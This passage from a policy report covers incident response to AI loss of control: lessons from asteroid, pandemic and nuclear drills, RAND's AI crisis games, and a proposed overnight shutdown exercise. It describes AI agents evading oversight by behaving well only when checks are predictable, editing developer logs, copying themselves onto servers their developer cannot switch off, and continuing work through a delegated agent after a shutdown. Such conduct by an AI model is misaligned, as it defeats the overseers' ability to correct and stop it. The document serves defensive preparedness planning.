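Triggers fired on time when they were numbers or plant conditions that specialists had agreed on beforehand. The Ebola alarm was the slowest and depended most on a senior official's judgement under political pressure. AI triggers should not necessarily all be numerical, because an agent's intentions are far harder to measure than asteroid orbits or reactor cooling. The response to COVID-19 was slow even after the alarm was raised.

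The sample is also skewed. Inquiries follow disasters and embarrassments, so it omits the many alerts that people handled quietly and well. Investigators already know the outcome when they decide which warnings mattered.

### How far the lessons carry over

An AI system might read the emergency plan and change its behavior in response. Asteroids, viruses and reactors cannot, although viruses evolve and reactors can surprise their operators. If a developer published the time of its next check, as the asteroid network does for its observations, the system would know when to behave well. Missile warning is the partial exception among the older cases, because the other side could see American forces preparing and prepare in turn. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to President Carter about the danger. But an AI agent with enough access could also edit its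 developer's logs, whereas the Soviet Union could not change what American radars showed.

Most of these hazards also have a long record. Asteroids reach the lowest rung of their public scale two or three times a year, so astronomers have seen ratings rise and fall many times. Health agencies have far fewer pandemics to learn from. WHO's review committee warned that the four influenza pandemics between 1918 and 2009 were too few to show even whether pandemics were becoming milder. There is no record of severe AI loss of control, so thresholds for the upper levels will be guesses for some time.

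Speed is the most practical difference. OpenAI's agents took over several of Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours. The asteroid network took two days to go from trigger to notice, and WHO's committee took a week to change its mind in January 2020. Both would have been far too slow. The response to the 1979 alarm would have been fast enough, but it relied on people at their consoles day and night with a direct line to each sensor station. The asteroid network's central clearing house for observations does not have the staff to work around the clock. An AI contact point could copy the asteroid notice almost word for word, but it would need people on duty at all hours, as an air defence centre does.

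## Testing the plan with exercises

A drill can reveal a phone number that no longer works, a deputy with no authority to sign, or two officers who interpret the same trigger differently. Finding these problems in a drill does far less harm than finding them in an emergency. How many a drill reveals depends on how much of the plan people actually carry out.

| Exercise | What people do | What it can reveal | What it misses |
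|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Sit in a room and say what they would do | Unclear authority, missing measures, disagreement about levels | Whether anyone answers the phone or the stop command works |
| Communications test | Ring or message every contact without warning | Dead numbers, empty desks, messages nobody can open | Whether the person who answers knows what to do |
| Full exercise | Carry out the plan at their own desks, against a real clock | Delays between steps, broken tools, tired shifts | How people behave when the danger is real |

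Testing of a draft plan should start with a tabletop exercise, because two hours of discussion can reveal gaps in authority that would otherwise spoil a full exercise. Communications tests cost almost nothing, so a contact point can run one every month, at a different hour each time. A full exercise is worth the expense once people know their roles and answer the phones.

Gathering everyone in one room can also hide problems. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a NATO-linked exercise in which some participants joined from Poland and others from their home countries. The teams struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones, and an observer noted that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". In a single room, participants would probably have coordinated in person, and nobody would have noticed the problem.

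### Graded drills in nuclear power

US nuclear plants hold some of the strictest emergency exercises. Every two years, each plant runs a full exercise with its own staff and state and local authorities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) evaluates the plant's response, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates the authorities' response.

Each plant also tracks how often, over the previous two years, its staff were accurate and on time when they had to classify an emergency, notify the authorities or recommend protection for the public. Most of these occasions are drills. A plant that scores below 90% can expect closer attention from the NRC. With 60 such occasions, a plant would fall below that threshold on its seventh failure.

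NRC inspectors also check how well a plant reviews its own exercise. If managers miss a serious mistake, the inspectors can record that as a separate fault, which gives managers a reason to look hard for mistakes. An AI developer that grades its own drills should face the same check.

Predictable drills can teach bad habits. If every drill at a nuclear plant ends in a large release of radiation, staff learn to recommend an evacuation before instrument readings justify it. Since 2011 the NRC has required plants to vary their scenarios and include some with little or no release. AI exercises likewise need some cases in which an agent that looks suspicious turns out to be harmless.

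Plants nearly always score above 90%, and an outsider cannot tell from the score whether their staff are very good or the drills are too easy.

The IAEA runs international emergency exercises. The smallest check whether national contact points respond, and the largest, held every three to five years, simulates a severe emergency for about a day and a half. In June 2025 Romania hosted one of the largest kind, based on a simulated accident at its Cernavodă plant, and more than 75 countries took part. These exercises are probably the best model for testing cross-border AI notifications, though countries sign up beforehand and may staff their contact points better than usual.

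### Two influenza exercises and the pandemic that followed

In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British exercise set in the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. Ministers attended simulated crisis meetings. The report concluded that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 lessons.

The US health department ran the Crimson Contagion exercise with federal agencies and 12 states from January to August 2019. In its scenario, influenza spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans.

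| | Cygnus | Crimson Contagion |
|---|---|---|
| Main findings | Social care could not absorb a surge of patients; no clear overview of the whole response | Unclear federal leadership; too little money and equipment; confusion over states' requests |
| Fixed before Covid-19 | Officials drafted an emergency bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020 | Very little, in the five months available |
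| Recurred in 2020 | Hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes in a month, many without a test | The health department led at first and FEMA took over in March; states competed for masks and ventilators |

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that officials had fully addressed only eight of the 22 Cygnus lessons when the pandemic struck. Planning for a no-deal Brexit had taken staff away from the work, which explains some of the delay, but the government had had more than three years to address the lessons.

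In its first report, in July 2024, the inquiry also concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because it planned for influenza. But in February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, officials had rehearsed for a coronavirus in a smaller exercise called Alice, which dealt with an outbreak of MERS. Participants asked for work on quarantine and contact tracing, but little came of it. A better choice of scenario would therefore not have been enough without somebody to follow up the findings.

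The Americans have a better excuse, since nobody can rebuild a national supply of masks in five months, but they could have settled who was in charge. In January 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, added the health department's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk areas, citing unclear roles among other persistent problems.

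Outsiders had little chance to press for changes because neither report was published until the pandemic had exposed the weaknesses. The US government had marked its draft report as not for public release, but The New York Times published it in March 2020. The British government published the Cygnus report that October.

The inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. The government held Exercise Pegasus in stages during the autumn of 2025, covering the emergence, containment and mitigation of an outbreak. It used a virus other than influenza, which earlier exercises had usually relied on. It will be some time before anyone can judge whether the findings led to changes.

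### Exercises on AI

RAND has run the largest known series of AI crisis games. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at intellectual work.) *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of the game closest to loss of control, with different players.

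Fifty people took part in those runs. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each run took two hours. The players acted as heads of national security departments advising the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, players learned that the AI agents responsible had spread worldwide and were taking control of factories.

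The players' choices in the first turn depended on whether they suspected China or a runaway AI. Players who suspected China wanted to move against possible Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a runaway AI was responsible, the players wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They saw that they could hardly do both. They found some steps that made sense in either case, including better protecting infrastructure and military communications and isolating suspect data centres.

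In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups also discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. Some players thought civilians could help, while others feared they would wreck equipment needed for the response.

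The players lacked a good deal of what they wanted:

- a way to shut down particular systems instead of all of them
- a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure and how to disconnect it
- communications that the agents could not have compromised
- staff who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly
- backup systems for finance, food and health care
- a private channel to Beijing about runaway AI

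The United States and China have begun to close the last gap by announcing an incident channel. The other gaps are useful leads for a planner, but the evidence for them is fairly weak. The researchers set out to learn which capabilities players wished they had, and players who are asked that during a simulated catastrophe will name some. The games also don't show which of these capabilities would have changed the outcome. Smith and colleagues plan to test this by giving some of them to future players.

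The European exercises that RAND ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila involved more serving decision-makers. In each session in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

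These sessions exposed a conflict of interest that planners could easily miss. To act against FlowGPT, ministers had to oppose a company they had publicly funded and admit that they had governed it badly. RAND found that they also had no independent way to judge its model and relied on what the developer chose to tell them. A government with a stake in a developer should therefore give the power to declare an incident to an official outside the department that made the investment. The scenario was about misuse, though, so participants did not have to deal with a system that ignored its developer.

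RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven more games, held between June 2025 and April 2026. Players faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited public anger about AI and escalated to attacks on AI infrastructure. They struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond. The games also suggested that state and local officials might be the first to encounter the problem, without clear communication with federal agencies. The same could happen in a loss-of-control incident if an AI agent got into the systems of a city's water company, so local emergency staff need the contact point's number too.

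The US government's own exercises began with cyber security. In June 2024 CISA held a tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes it as the first such federal exercise. More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia working through a simulated cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA held a second exercise in San Francisco that September, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents.

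CISA did not say what incident the June exercise simulated, which is standard practice according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Companies speak more freely about their weaknesses in private, but outsiders can't tell whether the participants did well.

Later American exercises have mostly been about hostile states. On 27 April 2026 the US Army brought 14 cyber security executives to the Pentagon for a scenario in which an adversary used AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond, according to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. The Army wanted to find AI tools it could adopt. EIN Presswire also reports that members of the House of Representatives played a closed-door war game about a crisis over Taiwan, in which an AI agent simulated cyberattacks on American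 ports and railways. In both games someone was directing the AI, so players could hope to deter that person.

Other events have been held more for learning than for testing a plan. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws on a full-day exercise that CIGI held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025 to explore how AI might develop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation at a Washington symposium that April. Such events can give officials a valuable introduction to the subject, but they don't test the officials' own phone lists or legal powers.

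In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relayed an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were working through scenarios in which AI disrupts banking, the internet, power or water. One focus was how to educate Congress after a major incident. OpenAI said that it "conducts preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios. OpenAI had dropped safety drills from its published framework, so the statement is mildly reassuring. But discussing how Congress might react doesn't give an on-call engineer practice at stopping a run.

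### What nobody has tested in public

No government appears to have published an exercise in which serving duty staff carried out a response to AI loss of control, though some may have held one in secret. Smith and colleagues' four games included serving officials, but RAND initiated them, and the players gave advice without carrying it out.

In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how the UK should respond to incidents involving AI agents, but did not mention an exercise. CISA is preparing tabletop exercises in which operators of critical infrastructure will practise isolating compromised systems and restoring essential services, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*. The programme is about cyberattacks, but operators would need the same skills against a runaway agent. It had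 no launch date in mid-October.

Several important steps still have no public test:

- an official ordering a developer to shut a model down, and somebody checking that it has stopped
- a cloud company finding and disconnecting one customer's machine at night on a government's order
- a duty officer in Washington notifying one in Beijing of an AI incident
- an officer standing an incident down while people press for the service to return

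The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June came closest to testing a shutdown order, but the company cooperated and its models were not resisting. Another partial example comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff ended test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. That was quick, but the institute controlled the machines and did not need anyone's permission.

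The same article uses an invented example to explain why a test must check more than the control panel. An operator withdraws an AI system's authority to redirect military shipments. The main interface confirms the order, so the operator believes the problem is over. But another agent, to which the system had passed some of the work, keeps making changes through a separate service. An exercise would catch this only if somebody compared the confirmation with independent records of what the agents did next.

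The effort required is not a good reason to leave these steps untested. A test of one shutdown order might need twenty people for a night, while about 8,000 people took part in NATO's simulated collective-defence exercise STEADFAST DUEL in 2026.

### What a tabletop exercise cannot show

Players in a tabletop exercise know that their decisions will do no harm. A player who orders a shutdown does not have to explain it to a hospital or watch a share price fall the next morning. Players may therefore be bolder than they would be in a real incident. They may also be more willing to wait, because the facilitator will move the clock forward if they can't decide.

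An exercise's designers choose what happens in it, and readers can mistake those choices for findings, as with the unidentified attacker in the first turn of Smith and colleagues' game. Repeating a game with new players shows whether different people react to the script in the same way, but not whether the script resembles a real incident.

Exercise designers also tend to leave out mundane failures. A scenario usually begins with a briefing from an expert who knows what is happening, but real responders may start with an overloaded server and a confusing alert. Gomez and colleagues avoid invented events by walking through ten past incidents, but the assessor still works from a tidy description.

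Reports on the published AI games give themes and wishes instead of scores. That suits research into an unfamiliar problem, which is how Smith and colleagues present their work. They also made small changes to the scenario between runs. But a government can't use the results to show improvement since last year. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), which argues for shared exercise criteria, points out that a completed assessment doesn't prove that defences and response procedures will work together. Shared criteria would help with AI too, because a developer that sets its own pass mark has a reason to set it low.

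### An exercise on the five-level ladder

An illustrative exercise starts at 22:00 on a Friday and lasts six hours, with whoever is on shift at a developer, a national contact point and a cloud company. The staff know the month of the exercise but not the night. A small control team plays everyone else, including a foreign government.

A second team of trained officers sits in another building. It receives the same information at the same times and writes down the level it would declare, but it makes no calls. Comparing the two teams' levels shows whether different people interpret the ladder the same way.

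| Time | New information | Correct level | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | An agent in a coding test has used a password that its task does not list | 2 | Whether the duty lead declares an incident or only changes the password |
| 22:40 | A university emails the developer's public security address to say that the agent has signed in to its servers without permission | 3 | Whether an outsider's warning reaches the duty lead at night |
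| 23:20 | **False lead:** another address in the university's logs once appeared in a report on foreign government hackers; it belongs to a privacy service with thousands of users | 3 | Whether anyone blames a foreign government before checking |
| 00:00 | The cloud company finds a copy of the agent on a rented server that the developer cannot switch off | 4 | Whether the developer asks for an official order at once |
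| 00:10 | **Unreachable official:** the person who can give that order does not answer | 4 | Whether the deputy takes over |
| 01:00 | A second copy is running at a small firm abroad; the foreign contact point acknowledges a request for help, but the firm does not respond | 4, then 5 two hours after the request | Whether anyone keeps track of the two hours |

The official has agreed beforehand to ignore the phone, and only the control team knows this. The first copy is a harmless program that the control team has placed on a real rented server. The cloud company has consented, and its staff must actually find and disconnect the right machine. The exercise therefore tests part of a shutdown without affecting any customer.

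The false lead doesn't change the correct escalation level, and the team should keep treating the agent as the developer's own. The team may quietly ask an intelligence agency about the address. It fails the exercise if it accuses a foreign government or stops looking for copies of the agent because it thinks it has found a human culprit.

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time to declare Levels 2 and 3 | 60 minutes from the information |
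| Time to declare Levels 4 and 5 | 15 minutes from the moment the trigger is met |
| First notice to the national contact point | 60 minutes from the declaration of Level 3 |
| Content of that notice | Level, confidence, whether the agent is still running, who can stop it, a phone number |
| Handover to the deputy | 25 minutes from the first unanswered call |
| Disconnection of the first copy | 60 minutes from the deputy's order, confirmed in the cloud company's network records |
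| Agreement between the two teams | Same level on at least five of the six pieces of information |
| Calls answered by someone able to act | At least 19 of 20, over several months of separate tests |

These time limits are initial guesses. Levels 4 and 5 have a shorter limit because their triggers are plain facts, whereas an officer may need to read logs to recognise Level 2 or 3. An hour is still slow compared with human attackers. The security company Elastic found that they used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Automatic stops have to cover those first minutes, and the control team should check that they do.

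The second team writes its last answer at 03:30, when the two hours should have run out. If each team chose the right level 90% of the time, and the two never chose the same wrong level, they would agree on about 81% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9), or roughly five in six. At 80% accuracy, they would agree on 64%, or about four in six.

However, one night is not enough to tell these teams apart reliably. If the answers were independent, the 90% teams would reach the pass mark only about 68% of the time, and the 80% teams about 30%. The developer can easily get more evidence by giving both teams a set of written cases every few months and adding up the results.

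The mark for answered calls covers 20 calls for the same reason. A desk that answers only 80% of night calls would still answer all five calls in a short exercise about a third of the time, but it would answer at least 19 of 20 only about 7% of the time.

Staff should always be able to tell the exercise from a real event. Every message needs the word "exercise" in its title and text, and staff need an agreed phrase that means "this part is real". AI tools make these labels easier to lose. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third proposes an urgent response. An officer then sees three reports that seem to agree, all based on one invented event. The article recommends using passwords that work only for the exercise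 and expire afterwards, and testing the separation between the exercise and real operations by trying to break it.

The exercise script should not be stored on any system that the developer's AI agents can read. Otherwise an agent could learn how the responders behave, what they check and how long they take.

A full exercise once a year seems reasonable, with the details changed each time. In some years the suspicious agent should turn out to be harmless, so that teams also practise withdrawing a warning. In another year the exercise could begin with the foreign government reporting the incident. The plan should require an extra exercise whenever the named authority or the law changes.

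### Getting the findings fixed

After Cygnus, officials knew what was wrong and mostly did not finish fixing it. Every finding therefore needs one named owner, a date and a retest. The owner has to be someone with the power and budget to make the change, which may mean a minister. These are examples from the model exercise:

| Finding | Owner | Fix by | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The night desk had an old number for the deputy | Head of the national contact point | One week | An unannounced call at night |
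| The university's email sat unread for three hours | The developer's head of security | Two weeks | A test email on a Sunday |
| The teams disagreed about Levels 3 and 4 | The office that maintains the ladder | One month | Ten written cases for officers who have not seen them |
| The deputy had no legal power to sign the order | The responsible minister | Six months, with a second authorised official on call until then | The same step in the next exercise |

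The retest is the most important step because it shows whether the change helped. Without one, the owner can close a finding by sending staff a memo. US nuclear regulation provides a precedent. When FEMA finds a fault serious enough to cast doubt on whether local authorities could protect the public, those authorities are expected to correct it within 120 days, repeating part of the exercise if necessary.

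Other crises will compete for the same staff, as Brexit planning did. The owner of an exercise finding who needs more time should have to ask a more senior official for a new deadline and give a written reason. If the finding concerns the power to stop a running system, the legislature should also hear about the delay.

The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an emergency exercise, and within six months an action plan setting out who will do what. These documents could reveal weaknesses, such as a national night desk that does not answer, to an attacker or an AI agent. Officials can avoid most of this risk by immediately publishing only the number of findings, their general subject, the owners and the dates, and withholding the details until a retest shows that the fault is fixed. If a fault is still open after a year, an independent auditor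 with access to the secret version could decide whether publishing more would do more good than harm.
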